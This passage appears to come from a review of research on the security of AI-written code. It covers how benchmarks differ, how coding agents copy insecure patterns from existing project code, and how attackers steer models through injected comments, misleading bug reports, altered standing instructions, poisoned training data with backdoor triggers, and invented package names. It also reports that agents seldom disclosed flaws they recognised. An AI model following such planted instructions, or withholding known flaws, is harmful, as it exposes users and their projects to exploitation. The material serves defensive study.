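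An average like this can stay the same while the best models improve. GPT-5.5 scored 68% in the latest edition, but more than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%, and each of those lowers the average even if few people use that model. A company choosing a model should go by that model's score rather than the average.

The verdicts also come from Veracode's own scanner, so they include the usual false positives and false negatives of static analysis. The "correctness" that Veracode contrasts with security is correct syntax, now above 95%, which is much easier to achieve than passing functional tests. The scanner flagged almost half of the generated code in 2025 and still does in 2026, but the series can't show how much of the generated code works or how much of it an attacker could exploit.

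### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but vulnerable code in 13% of its attempts at CWEval and 64% at LSCBench. How secure a model's code looks therefore depends at least as much on the test as on the model.

Task size alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two benchmarks, although a CWEval function is about ten lines long and an LSCBench task can involve thousands. Within LSCBench, the code written for larger tasks was not less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate rose from 20.0% when it filled in a function to 30.7% when it rebuilt a large part of the project, even though it produced working code less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap leads the agent to reproduce the original, vulnerable design, whereas an agent that builds the whole module chooses its own checks.

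Task selection probably explains more of it. For the part of LSCBench that comes from public vulnerabilities, the researchers deliberately picked hard cases, where the fix touched many files and lines in a large project. The mix of weaknesses also matters. Log injection, a mistake almost every model makes in CWEval, makes up 56% of the 105 tasks in RealSec-bench. No model in RealSec-bench wrote working and secure code in more than 8% of attempts, but most failures were unrelated to security. Even the best model passed the functional tests only 16% of the time.

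The same type of weakness can be easy to avoid in one benchmark and nearly impossible in another. Every model family improved on request forgery in CWEval, but hardly any LSCBench attempt avoided it. A CWE number identifies the kind of mistake but is a poor guide to how hard it is to notice.

The figures also depend on how a study decides whether code is vulnerable. Veracode relies on a scanner. Wang and colleagues start with one, then have several language models overrule the alarms that look false. CWEval, LSCBench and SusVibes use tests that run the program. Since scanners miss many exploitable programs and flag some harmless ones, a 56% figure from a scanner can't be compared directly with a 25% figure from exploits.

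Results can differ even when the model and the benchmark are the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 24% on SusVibes in Kabanov's study, but 13.4% with the coding tool Cursor on the SusVibes leaderboard that Compagna runs at Endor Labs. Compagna's team throws out solutions that agents copied from the project's version history. If Kabanov's agents could also read that history, his rates would be too high. The different agent software could also explain the gap.

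Finally, measuring the share of code that is vulnerable counts every flaw equally. *From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) instead weighted each flaw by its typical severity, how often the model produced it and how likely a user was to phrase the request that way. Of the seven open-weight models tested, CodeLlama 70B had the highest share of vulnerable code, at 32%, but the best weighted score, because many of its flaws were of a less severe type. It scored 3.9 and the next two models scored 4.0, a difference too small to give its first place much weight. Still, the example shows that ranking models by safety requires deciding how to compare one serious flaw with several minor ones.

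### What the scores don't say about everyday code

It is tempting to conclude from LSCBench that three quarters of all working code from AI agents is vulnerable. The tasks rule this out. As *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* explains for SusVibes, a human developer once implemented every feature in the benchmark in a vulnerable way. A tester who wanted the rate for ordinary work would have to multiply:

share of programs with such a flaw = share of tasks that invite it × failure rate on those tasks

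If 5% of requests invite a serious mistake and the agent makes it 75% of the time, 3.75% of its programs contain one. If half of the requests invite one, as they might for a team that builds login and payment pages, 37.5% of the programs do. The benchmarks estimate only how often the agent makes the mistake when a request invites it, and only for the weakness each task targets.

The same selection means these tasks can't be used to compare agents with people. The original developers would score zero because the tasks were chosen from their failures, so an agent's score of 25% doesn't show that it writes more secure code than they do. For a fair comparison, other programmers would have to do the same tasks without knowing about the flaw.

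### Vulnerabilities in released software

Evidence from real products avoids the problem of artificial tasks but has other problems. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public database from Georgia Tech's SSLab research group, collects published vulnerabilities that AI-generated code introduced. For 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, it lists 78 CVEs linked to AI tools, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

In one entry, linked to Claude Code, someone who had not logged in to an application called MyTube could become an administrator by registering a passkey. In another, linked to the coding agent Devin, an attacker could overload a PDF tool with a small compressed file that expands until the memory runs out. These flaws, a missing access check and resource exhaustion, resemble ones that testers found in generated applications, and they confirm that such flaws reach released software.

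The count of 78 is hard to turn into an estimate of the true total. Georgia Tech SSLab scanned 46,831 security advisories, but only 24% came with a fix. Without a fix, it is much harder to find out which change introduced the flaw, let alone which tool wrote it. Flaws from AI use that leaves no visible trace are presumably missing too, and a flaw written in early 2026 may not be found for years. For these reasons, the true number is probably higher. But the group also warns that the results may contain errors, and a language model, GPT-5.4, verified the two entries above, so some attributions may be wrong.

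Many of the advisories concern code that is older than any coding agent, so dividing 78 by the number of advisories would not give AI's share of vulnerabilities. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how much AI-written code the affected projects contained and how closely anyone had examined it. They would also need the same figures for code written by people in those projects over the same period.

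## Do vulnerabilities already in a project carry over into new code?

Most sizeable projects contain old vulnerabilities. A coding agent could copy them into new code even without an attacker, because it treats existing code as an example. If it does, its score on an external benchmark may be a poor guide to the security of the code it writes in that project.

The Copilot study gave an early sign that existing vulnerabilities carry over into new code. Nearly every suggestion was vulnerable next to an insecure database function, and none was next to a secure one. Pearce and colleagues also tried 14 other changes to the file, such as rewording a comment, misspelling words or using a different database library. The vulnerable share ranged from 4 of 25 programs to 13 of 23, so none of these changes had nearly as large an effect as the neighbouring function. An agent might behave differently because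 it chooses which files to open and, with a stronger model, might notice that an example is insecure.

### One task, different surroundings

To test agents, Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, set the same task in different versions of a project. The versions differ only in their related code, which is existing code that does something similar to what the task asks for. It is secure in one version, vulnerable in another and, where possible, absent in a third. They then compare secure pass rates:

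harm from insecure code = rate with no related code − rate with insecure related code

context-security gap = rate with secure related code − rate with insecure related code

The task, instructions and tests stay the same, so the related code causes any difference larger than chance would produce.

The first experiment has 96 web tasks, covering 24 services in four programming frameworks each. The agent builds a service in its own folder, alongside up to five finished services, its neighbours. The new service doesn't need its neighbours and the request doesn't mention them, but each shares at least one type of possible flaw with it. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had three attempts per task. Their secure pass rates averaged 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with none. For Claude Opus 5 the drop was 2.1 points, or about six programs in 288, which could be chance.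 Still, all three models did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones, where the average gain was 4.4 points.

The second experiment uses 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects, including the video library FFmpeg. In each task, the agent rewrites a few lines that once contained a memory-safety flaw. The researchers created a secure and an insecure version of the project by editing code elsewhere in it that does a similar job. They checked that these edits neither caused nor fixed the tested flaw. The experiment added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the other three models, with five attempts per task. On average, the secure pass rate was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

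One pair comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent has to write code that builds the path of a new file on one type of card. The code for another type already does this, roughly as follows:

```
path = parent folder's path
if path is too long to extend: reject      (secure version only)
add the file's two-byte number to path
```

Without the length check in the second line, a long path makes the program write past the end of the memory it reserved. GPT-5.6 Sol worked in much the same way in the two runs that Sun and colleagues publish. It found this code, noted that it matched the task and copied it. The copy included the length check only in the run where the original did. The attack failed in that run, and the program crashed in the other.

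### Why the two effects differ so much

The 3.4 and 35.4 points measure different things. The 3.4-point figure compares having insecure related code with having no related code, while the 35.4-point figure compares insecure related code with secure related code. The C and C++ tasks have no version without related code, because the missing lines depend on the project around them.

| Comparison of secure pass rates | Web tasks | C and C++ tasks |
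|---|---|---|
| Insecure related code against none | 3.4 points lower | Not measured |
| Secure related code against none | 4.4 points higher | Not measured |
| Insecure related code against secure | 7.8 points lower | 35.4 points lower |

The last row is the fair comparison, and the difference there is still large. Sun and colleagues attribute it to how much the agent needs the existing code. An agent can build a web service from its specification without opening the neighbouring folders, but it has to read OpenSC's existing code to fill a gap in it.

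The choice of tasks probably matters too. The C and C++ tasks included only flaws with similar code elsewhere in the project, so there was always something close to copy. Each task tested for a single flaw, and the functional check was only that the project still compiled. A web service, by contrast, had to pass all its functional tests and withstand every attack, so insecure code nearby couldn't lower the score of a service that would have failed for some other reason. The 35.4 points therefore apply to gaps that have a close match nearby, and the effect may well be smaller for a typical change to a C project.

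### Telling the agent to follow the project, or to be careful

Teams often want new code to look like the old code. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's structure and style, the existing code had more influence, whether it was secure or insecure. On the web tasks, the harm to GLM 5.3 from insecure existing code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. On the C and C++ tasks, the gap between secure and insecure versions grew from 25–49 points, depending on the model, to 39–55 points.

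A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the C and C++ gap for every model, as did a general reminder to follow security best practices, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt in the secure versions but in only 68% of attempts in the insecure ones. On the web tasks, the warning returned Claude Opus 5 to the rate it had with no neighbours but did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow the project's style. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code, not just the insecure parts.

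A line such as "follow our existing conventions" in a rules file therefore affects the security of new code, although few teams would think of it as a security setting. Whether it makes the code more or less secure depends on the conventions.

### The agents often knew better

Agents can often recognise the flaws they copy into new code. After the C and C++ tasks, Sun and colleagues asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to review the vulnerable code each had just written for bugs. On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases.

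The models rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. In their final messages on the original tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. The other three models never did.

This suggests that a separate review step would catch many copied flaws, but 69.9% is an optimistic estimate of how well it would work. The researchers asked only agents whose code was vulnerable, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would report bugs in sound code. The agents' explanations are weak evidence by themselves, since a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact, but they have some support here because the paired tasks had already shown that the existing code made the difference.

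### Taking away a safeguard, adding a bad example

Yu and colleagues controlled what the model read, whereas Sun and colleagues changed the project and let the agent decide what to read. For each CASE-Bench task, experts had marked the project's safeguards, the code that enforces or defines the relevant security rule. A model wrote working and secure code in 12.6% of attempts when it saw only the file the missing code belonged in, and in 24.8% when it also saw the safeguards and the path an attack would take.

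The researchers then removed one kind of safeguard at a time, using three of their six models. The secure pass rate fell by 3.9 to 8.1 points, depending on the kind. To check whether the shorter context had caused the drop, they repeated the test with irrelevant code of the same length in the safeguard's place. The rate still fell by 3.6 to 7.7 points, so the length had little effect compared with the safeguard's content. Of the programs that stopped passing, somewhat more than half still worked but were now exploitable, and the rest no longer worked.

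In 74 tasks, the project also contained an insecure example that handled the same kind of untrusted input without a guard. Adding one such example to the context raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still there. The added length explains little of this increase, since irrelevant code of the same length raised the share by 0.6 points, and as much as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised it by no more than 0.9.

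Giving the model more of the project is an unreliable way to make its code more secure. When Yu and colleagues supplied up to 128,000 tokens of a project, the functional pass rate rose by 4.0 points, but the secure pass rate fell by 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that retrieving related code in Java projects sometimes helped models write working code but barely improved security, though they did not use exploit tests.

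### Who may amend a patient's record?

The OpenEMR task shows how a search for similar code can lead a model to the wrong example. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-2732* (2022), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the original flaw, which let any logged-in user amend a record, 8.3 out of 10 for severity. The model has to rewrite part of the page that saves amendments, and the project contains conflicting clues:

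| Where | What the code shows |
|---|---|
| The page that saves amendments | A check for a different permission, used only to decide how to display the form |
| The pages that list and print amendments | No permission check |
| The patient overview page | The correct rule, which requires permission to write amendments |

The pages that list and print amendments look most like the missing code, so a search for similar code finds them first. They are also the insecure examples. The overview page has the rule but does a different job. Yu and colleagues gave the task to six models three times each, with different selections of context:

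| What the model saw besides the request | Secure programs out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Only the file with the missing code | 0 |
| Code chosen by methods designed to produce working programs | 3 at most |
| Similar code plus general security advice | 1 |
| Code along the request's path from the form to the database, with its guards | 6 |
| The safeguard and attack path marked by experts | 12 |

General advice led to the login-only and administrator-only checks described earlier. One method based on Claude Code found the overview page but listed it after the unchecked pages, and only 3 of its 18 programs were secure. Four programs checked the permission only after processing the request, even though the model could see the right rule. Eighteen programs for one task are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the results show that a model must both find the rule and apply it in the right place.

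### What agents look for

Yu and colleagues also ran agents that could search the whole project. They used Claude Code and the research tool SWE-agent, with older models than those in the ETH Zurich study. The relevant safeguard appeared in only 27% to 36% of runs, depending on the agent. Where the project contained an insecure example, the agents came across it in 43% to 51% of runs. Of the agents' search queries, 71% included a functional term, such as a file format, and 9% included a security concept.

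When the agent never saw the safeguard, 12.7% of programs were working and secure, compared with about 27% when it did. Among the runs where the agent saw the safeguard, the rate was 34.5% when it used the safeguard and 15.8% when it didn't.

Unlike the edits to the context, this comparison shows only a correlation, because the runs that saw the safeguard weren't chosen at random. Agents may find the safeguard more often in easier tasks, or a run that searches thoroughly may also write more carefully. The link persisted when the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and projects, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation. The context edits make a causal link plausible, since supplying a missing safeguard did improve the code, but they don't measure how much an agent would gain from searching for safeguards itself.

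### Code that is no longer part of the program

An assistant's context can also include code that the project no longer uses. Some editors suggest a programmer's next change based partly on recently opened files and recent edits. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Zeta, the open model behind this feature in the Zed editor. They simulated a programmer typing a password into the code and then deleting it. In all 100 attempts, Zeta suggested putting the password back. When a settings file with secret keys had recently been open, 70% of suggestions contained secrets.

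Lyu and colleagues did not repeat these tests with a clean context, so we can't tell from most of their rates how much the context contributed. Without any planted example, the same model chose weak cryptography 90% of the time. The missing comparison matters less for passwords and keys, which a model could hardly guess without seeing them.

Programmers also disable old code by turning it into a comment. *Comment Traps* (2025) reports that defective code of this kind led GitHub Copilot and Cursor to write more defective code, and that telling them to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. These were software defects in general, not only vulnerabilities. An exploit test of the existing program would never find the commented-out code, because that code doesn't run.

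### Testing in the project itself

A security score measured in an empty folder does not carry over to a particular code base. On the web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate was 12.5 points higher when the neighbouring code was secure than when it was insecure, and its rate with no neighbouring code was between the two. A company that relied on the empty-folder rate would be too pessimistic about a well-kept project and too optimistic about a neglected one. To find its own rate, it has to run the agent in a copy of its project, with the rules file it uses there.

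The tasks should resemble code already in the project. Sun and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects when the neighbouring services had only flaws that couldn't occur in the new service. The total number of scanner alarms is therefore a poor guide to the risk. For example, an old SQL injection flaw matters if the next task involves a database query, but probably doesn't if the task is to resize an image.

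A company can also use the paired design to decide whether a clean-up is worthwhile. It would run a set of tasks several times, repair one type of flaw throughout a copy of the project, and run the same tasks again. If the new code is clearly more secure, that is a benefit beyond the repairs to the existing code.

The agent also adds to the code it will read later, so each flaw that gets through review can become an example for the next task. Sun and colleagues studied only one round of changes, so nobody knows how quickly a project's security would deteriorate this way. But when they told agents to follow the existing style, the new code was less secure with five insecure examples nearby than with one.

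## Can an attacker steer a model into writing vulnerable code?

A coding agent that copies insecure code by accident can also copy code that an attacker planted for it to find. Attackers also have more direct methods, depending on what they control. They can put instructions in material the model reads, change a user's standing instructions, spread wording that leads to insecure code when people copy it into their requests, contaminate a model's training data, or register a package name that models tend to invent.

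### A fair test of an attack

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the documentation of a library for unpacking archives, and a company asks its agent to write the document importer with that library. To measure what the instruction does, a tester can use the same paired design as the ETH Zurich experiments, changing only the documentation between the two sets of runs. A program counts as vulnerable if it works and the exploit succeeds:

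effect of the attack = vulnerable share with the instruction − vulnerable share without it

If 40 of 100 importers are vulnerable with the original documentation and 70 of 100 with the altered version, the instruction added 30 percentage points. Someone who tested only the altered documentation would report an attack success rate of 70%, wrongly attributing to the attacker flaws that the agent writes anyway. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, found that GPT-4o wrote code with several kinds of flaw, such as upload pages that accept dangerous files, even in response to harmless requests.

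The attack's success rate also depends on whether programs that don't work are included. If 80 of the 100 importers written with the altered documentation work, and 70 of those are vulnerable, the attack succeeded in 70% of attempts but in 88% of the working programs. The first figure is more useful to the attacker, and the second to a company deciding how far to trust a program that has passed its functional tests.

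A team will probably discard a program that doesn't work, along with the planted flaw, so the experiment has to include functional tests. It should also record whether a reviewer or scanner notices the flaw. Finally, it should let the attacker change the text after seeing the defence, as a real attacker would.

### Instructions in comments

Programmers mark unfinished work with "TODO" comments, and coding assistants often do that work. The model reads these comments in the same stream of text as the user's request. Unless something marks where each piece of text came from, the model can't reliably distinguish a colleague's note from an attacker's.

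*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested how often models act on comments that ask for insecure code. Ten small open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each completed 700 unfinished web functions, each containing such a comment, and 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. Five automatic detectors, including Bandit and a small language model, checked the completed code for weaknesses of at least medium severity.

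The detectors found security weaknesses in 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions with insecure comments, depending on the model, and in 1.7% to 5.1% of ordinary completions. One detector used handwritten patterns that might have matched the requested flaws too closely. Without it, the rates for the insecure comments fell to between about 46% and 79%, still far above the rates for ordinary tasks.

However, the two sets of tasks differ in more than the comment. Every function in the attack set passes a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offer little opportunity for a vulnerability. Some functions in the attack set would presumably have been vulnerable even with a harmless comment. The 17- to 49-fold difference between the two rates therefore reflects both the comment and the task. Munir and colleagues say that separating these effects would require testing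 the same function with two different comments and using an oracle for the specific flaw.

The study also measures whether a model complies with an insecure comment, not whether a full attack would succeed. The user's request was to complete every part marked as a TODO, so a model that acted on the comment was following the user's instructions. The experiment leaves out the other steps of a real attack. The comment might be in a file from somebody else, which the assistant would first have to load. The model would then have to act on a comment that the user hadn't pointed it to, and a developer would have to accept the result.

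Still, the models seldom rejected an insecure comment or found a safer way to do the job. Training them to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause. Munir and colleagues also tested versions of three models from before this training, and those versions wrote vulnerable code 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points more often. They also report that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused a direct request for code that would let visitors' input set administrator attributes, but wrote the code when a comment in an unfinished program asked for the same thing. One example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

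An attacker can also plant an example instead of an instruction. Some assistants search a collection of code for examples related to the request and add them to the context. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), the attacker takes sound code for a task that developers are likely to request and adds a flaw. The flawed version keeps similar names and comments, so the search still finds it. *CodeSentinel* (2026), which presents a defence that cleans up code before the model reads it, lists subtler attacks that only rename parts of a program or rewrite it without changing what it does, leaving no suspicious instructions for a reviewer to find.

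### Misleading bug reports

Attacks through bug reports are closer to the complete path from attacker to vulnerable code, because the agent's job is to act on the report. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can file a report with a project but can't change its code. A language model wrote five misleading reports for each of 150 real bugs from open-source projects, one per type of security flaw. Each report describes the real bug but includes invented technical details that lead the agent to add an insecure helper function and call it from the repaired code.

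A simple agent then used GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R to try to fix the bugs. An attack counted as successful only if the patch passed the project's tests and contained the intended flaw in code that would run. On average, attacks succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. An agent is unlikely to write such a specific flaw by accident, so the rate without the manipulation is presumably close to zero.

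Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already misled another agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This selection probably raised the success rate, though a real attacker could test reports the same way. A more serious limit is that the planted functions take their dangerous input from environment variables, which are settings on the computer that runs the program. An outsider usually can't change those, so they would need another way in to use the flaw. The 51.7% therefore measures how often a report makes the agent add dangerous code, and an outsider could probably exploit that code less often.

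In an earlier study, *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) led agents to put the flaw in a branch of the program that runs only for a particular input. The project's tests never supply that input, so the patch passes. In the most successful case, 91% of the patches that passed the tests were vulnerable. Every comparison method, including submitting the original report unchanged, stayed below 20%. The 91% can't be compared directly with Trad and colleagues' 51.7%, which is a share of all attempts rather than only of patches that passed.

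An exploit written for an old vulnerability, as in CASE-Bench and LSCBench, would probably miss flaws like these. In an experiment, testers know what to look for because they planted the flaw themselves.

### Standing instructions

Unlike a bug report, which affects one task, a standing instruction affects every task that follows. Ryu and colleagues studied ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting whose text the service adds to each of the user's requests. They assume an attacker who has stolen the user's password and changes the setting. As of June 2025, ChatGPT did not notify the user of such a change, and the text appeared only in the settings menu.

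GPT-4o's response depended on the flaw. It followed plain instructions to use encryption keys that were too short or to write secret keys into a log. It ignored an instruction to build database queries insecurely, but it accepted a supposedly protective function that filtered out the wrong character. In other cases it wrote the flawed code with a warning to the user. Ryu and colleagues could often suppress the warning, or make the model call the flaw by a nonsense name that the user wouldn't recognise.

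These tests date from January 2025, and newer models may well resist more of the instructions. The faulty protective function is still worth including in a test, because a reviewer who looks for a check on the input will find one and may not notice that it doesn't work.

A coding agent's rules file also holds standing instructions, but the results for ChatGPT may only partly apply to it. A change to a rules file normally appears in the project's history, where a colleague can question it, whereas only the user can see a change to a private setting. However, a malicious line in the rules file affects everyone who uses the agent on that project. The line doesn't have to mention a vulnerability. If the project already contains insecure code, "follow the project's style" can be enough to make the agent write more of it.

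### Wording that users copy

People copy requests, templates and function descriptions from tutorials and forums. If the copied text includes an instruction to write insecure code, the model treats it as the user's own request. Defences that try to separate the user's instructions from untrusted text can't help here, because the user has pasted the attacker's words into the trusted part of the prompt.

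*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three methods for making models write secure code withstand changes in wording. SVEN adds a learned prefix that pushes the model toward secure code. SafeCoder is the fine-tuning method that reduced the share of working programs in CWEval. PromSec repairs code repeatedly until a scanner finds no more weaknesses or the method reaches its attempt limit.

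The researchers rewrote the comments and docstrings, which describe in the code what a function does. One version reversed the security advice, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". Another rephrased the instructions as a beginner's informal question, which an ordinary user might ask innocently.

They first scored each method as its developers had, using scanners on its own test set. Reversed advice lowered SVEN's share of secure programs from 93.7% to about 81% and SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 80.6%, while PromSec's rose from 88% to 95%.

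The researchers then gave all three methods tasks from one Python benchmark, and checked the results with CodeQL and with unit tests that cover both function and security:

| Method | Measure | Original wording | Reversed advice | Beginner's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| SVEN | Working and secure in unit tests | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
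| SafeCoder | Secure according to CodeQL | 64.8% | 71.8% | 37.3% |
| SafeCoder | Working and secure in unit tests | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | Secure according to CodeQL | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| PromSec | Working and secure in unit tests | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

None of the methods did well in the unit tests. SafeCoder's score barely changed with reversed advice, but it was already low. PromSec's score fell the most, even though CodeQL rated its code as almost perfect throughout. After either change in wording, more than 70% of PromSec's programs didn't run properly.

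The results are less useful to an attacker than these drops suggest. The share of programs that ran but failed a test, for any reason, did not rise noticeably for any method. Most of the loss came from programs that didn't run and tasks where the model produced nothing, so the rewording mostly made the methods useless rather than making their code exploitable. A score that combines function and security falls in both cases. The underlying models, such as CodeLlama 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are also several years old.

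### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before a model is trained, by publishing flawed code where its developers will collect training data. Munir and colleagues trace this idea back to Schuster and colleagues, who poisoned code completion systems in 2021. A later attack, TrojanPuzzle, hid the harmful examples in docstrings, where checks of the training data would miss them. CodeBreaker (2024) used a language model to hide the flaws from detection tools. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a finding that pretrained models were easier to poison than models trained from scratch. That finding is relevant to companies that fine-tune an existing model on code from outside sources.

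An attacker can try to make a model write insecure code in general, or can plant a backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code only when its context contains a trigger, such as a particular comment. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes the training data for each attack. To plant a backdoor, the attacker supplies pairs of examples, one secure and one with an insecure replacement, so that the model learns when to switch. For the general attack, the attacker supplies only insecure examples.

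The usual way of estimating a flaw rate, by testing a sample of the model's code, can miss a backdoor because the results apply only to requests like those tested. If none of those requests contains the trigger, even a million clean programs would not reveal the backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it or look for signs of tampering in the model.

Recent work has made the attacks more practical. *Poison with Style* (2026) builds poisoned examples for five types of weakness and checks that the code is otherwise of good quality, which presumably makes the examples harder to filter out. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who rates a model's answers, and the developers then train the model on those ratings. Given a secure code sample and one that switched off the check that a program is talking to the right server, the poisoned model chose the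 insecure one in 53% of cases. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model had lost its preference for the secure sample without gaining a strong one for the insecure sample. The attack works only if the developers train on user feedback without filtering out the malicious ratings.

### Packages that don't exist

OWASP warns that attackers can register package names that models invent, an attack known as slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The attacker doesn't have to influence the model, only ask it many programming questions and collect the names it invents. The harm comes from the package, so the generated code may contain no flaw of its own.

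Spracklen and colleagues published the standard measurement of how often models invent package names in 2025, based on 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek, the open-weight model, was no longer clearly worse than the commercial ones. But the best of the five did no better than the best model from 2024.

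All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one could reach users of several AI companies, although the registries block some names. Churilov estimates that querying the models on this scale costs about $1,160, and registration is free.

Few people seem to have registered the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 such names, somebody registered 25 within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

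Invented package names are easy to overcount. Churilov first compared the names with an old list of packages, then checked them against the live registries, which lowered the measured rates by about a fifth. Some real packages had been missing from the old list, and some names counted as invented came from correct code, because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another.

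The rate also depends on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases for routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% for prompts designed as bait. An attacker who could get people to copy such a prompt would have many more chances to exploit an invented package name.

Checking that a package exists is a simple defence, but it fails once the attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second stage that judges a package by its name and registry information. *PackMonitor* (2026) prevents the model from writing invented package names, but this can also fail if the list of permitted packages includes the attacker's.

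### Who notices a planted flaw?

Scanners missed most of the flaws that Trad and colleagues planted through bug reports. Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of the patches that passed the tests and carried the flaw, depending on which model wrote them, and Bandit flagged 10% to 13%. The researchers also had language models review the reports and the patches. The best combination of these reviews with scanner results still misjudged about a third of all cases.

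In the study by Munir and colleagues, a small language model recognised 71% of the vulnerable completions, compared with 21% for Bandit. The 71% is slightly inflated because the same model had helped decide which completions counted as vulnerable. Without its vote, the figure was 68%.

People who aren't expecting an attack may also miss planted flaws. Ryu and colleagues had 21 volunteers, mostly graduate students with security training, use ChatGPT to write a small database program and an encryption program. The researchers had tampered with ChatGPT's standing instructions for eight of the volunteers, and seven of those eight submitted both programs with the planted flaws.

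The other 13 participants had a malicious browser extension. ChatGPT displayed its normal answer, but when the user clicked the copy button, the extension put a vulnerable version on the clipboard. Ten of the 13 submitted code with both flaws. One participant noticed that the pasted code was different, but assumed it was left over from the previous person. No test of the model would reveal this attack, because the extension changes the code after the model has answered, so testers have to examine the code that arrives in the project.

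All 21 participants used a manipulated ChatGPT, so it's unclear how many would have submitted vulnerable code without the attack. The tasks were also short, and no colleague reviewed the code. Still, the study provides evidence that people with security training can overlook such flaws in code they have just requested.

### When the attacker adapts

A defence can look strong because it was tested only against attacks its developers anticipated. Red-teaming is meant to avoid this by having people or programs search for ways past the defence. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, held in 2024 and 2025, teams competed over several tournaments, with some building automated attackers and others defending code models.

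Attackers' success rates rose in some cases and fell in others from one tournament to the next. The attacking system in *RedTWIZ* (2025) succeeded in 27.83% of attempts in the first tournament. Its team then added new strategies and a planning component, but its success rate had fallen to 12.29% by the third tournament, after the defenders had adapted to known attacks. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a redesigned attacker whose success rate against one defending team rose from 22% to over 90% between two tournaments. Against another team, its success rate at obtaining insecure code fell by about 20%.

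A success rate is therefore specific to the attack and defence tested, and it can change a great deal when either changes. It also depends on the judge, and *ASTRA* notes that an inaccurate one limited its scores for secure code generation. The *RedTWIZ* figures cover requests for malicious software such as ransomware as well as vulnerabilities in ordinary programs.

The attacks can look like ordinary requests. *RedCoder* (2025), another project from the challenge, spreads its attack over several turns of a conversation instead of asking for insecure code at once. *PurpCode* (2025) uses similar methods to train a safer model. Some of its requests are neutral and can be met with either secure or insecure code, while others ask the model to extend existing code in a way that naturally leads to a flaw. A model that only learned to refuse suspicious requests would miss these.

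For a company testing its own agent, a fixed list of attacks is therefore a minimum. The testers should also know how the defence works and have a stated number of attempts to bypass it, because even an unreliable attack is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts.

### Why not plant the flaw directly?

An attacker who can edit a repository can write the vulnerable line themselves instead of relying on a model to do it. Ryu and colleagues exclude attackers who control the victim's files because that kind of attack doesn't depend on AI. For the same reason, there is less cause to worry about an attacker who can change comments or a rules file in the project. Such an attacker might still prefer to plant an instruction, because a reviewer may read a line of prose less carefully than a change to the login code, and because the instruction can affect code that the agent writes months later.

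Most of the other methods don't require access to the repository:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs | Could they edit the project's code anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug report, forum answer or web page | Usually a free account or a website | No |
| Comments or documentation in a package the project uses | Control of the package, or an accepted contribution to it | No, but they may be able to put harmful code in the package |
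| Comments or a rules file in the project | An accepted change to the project | Yes |
| A user's standing instructions | The user's login details | Usually not |
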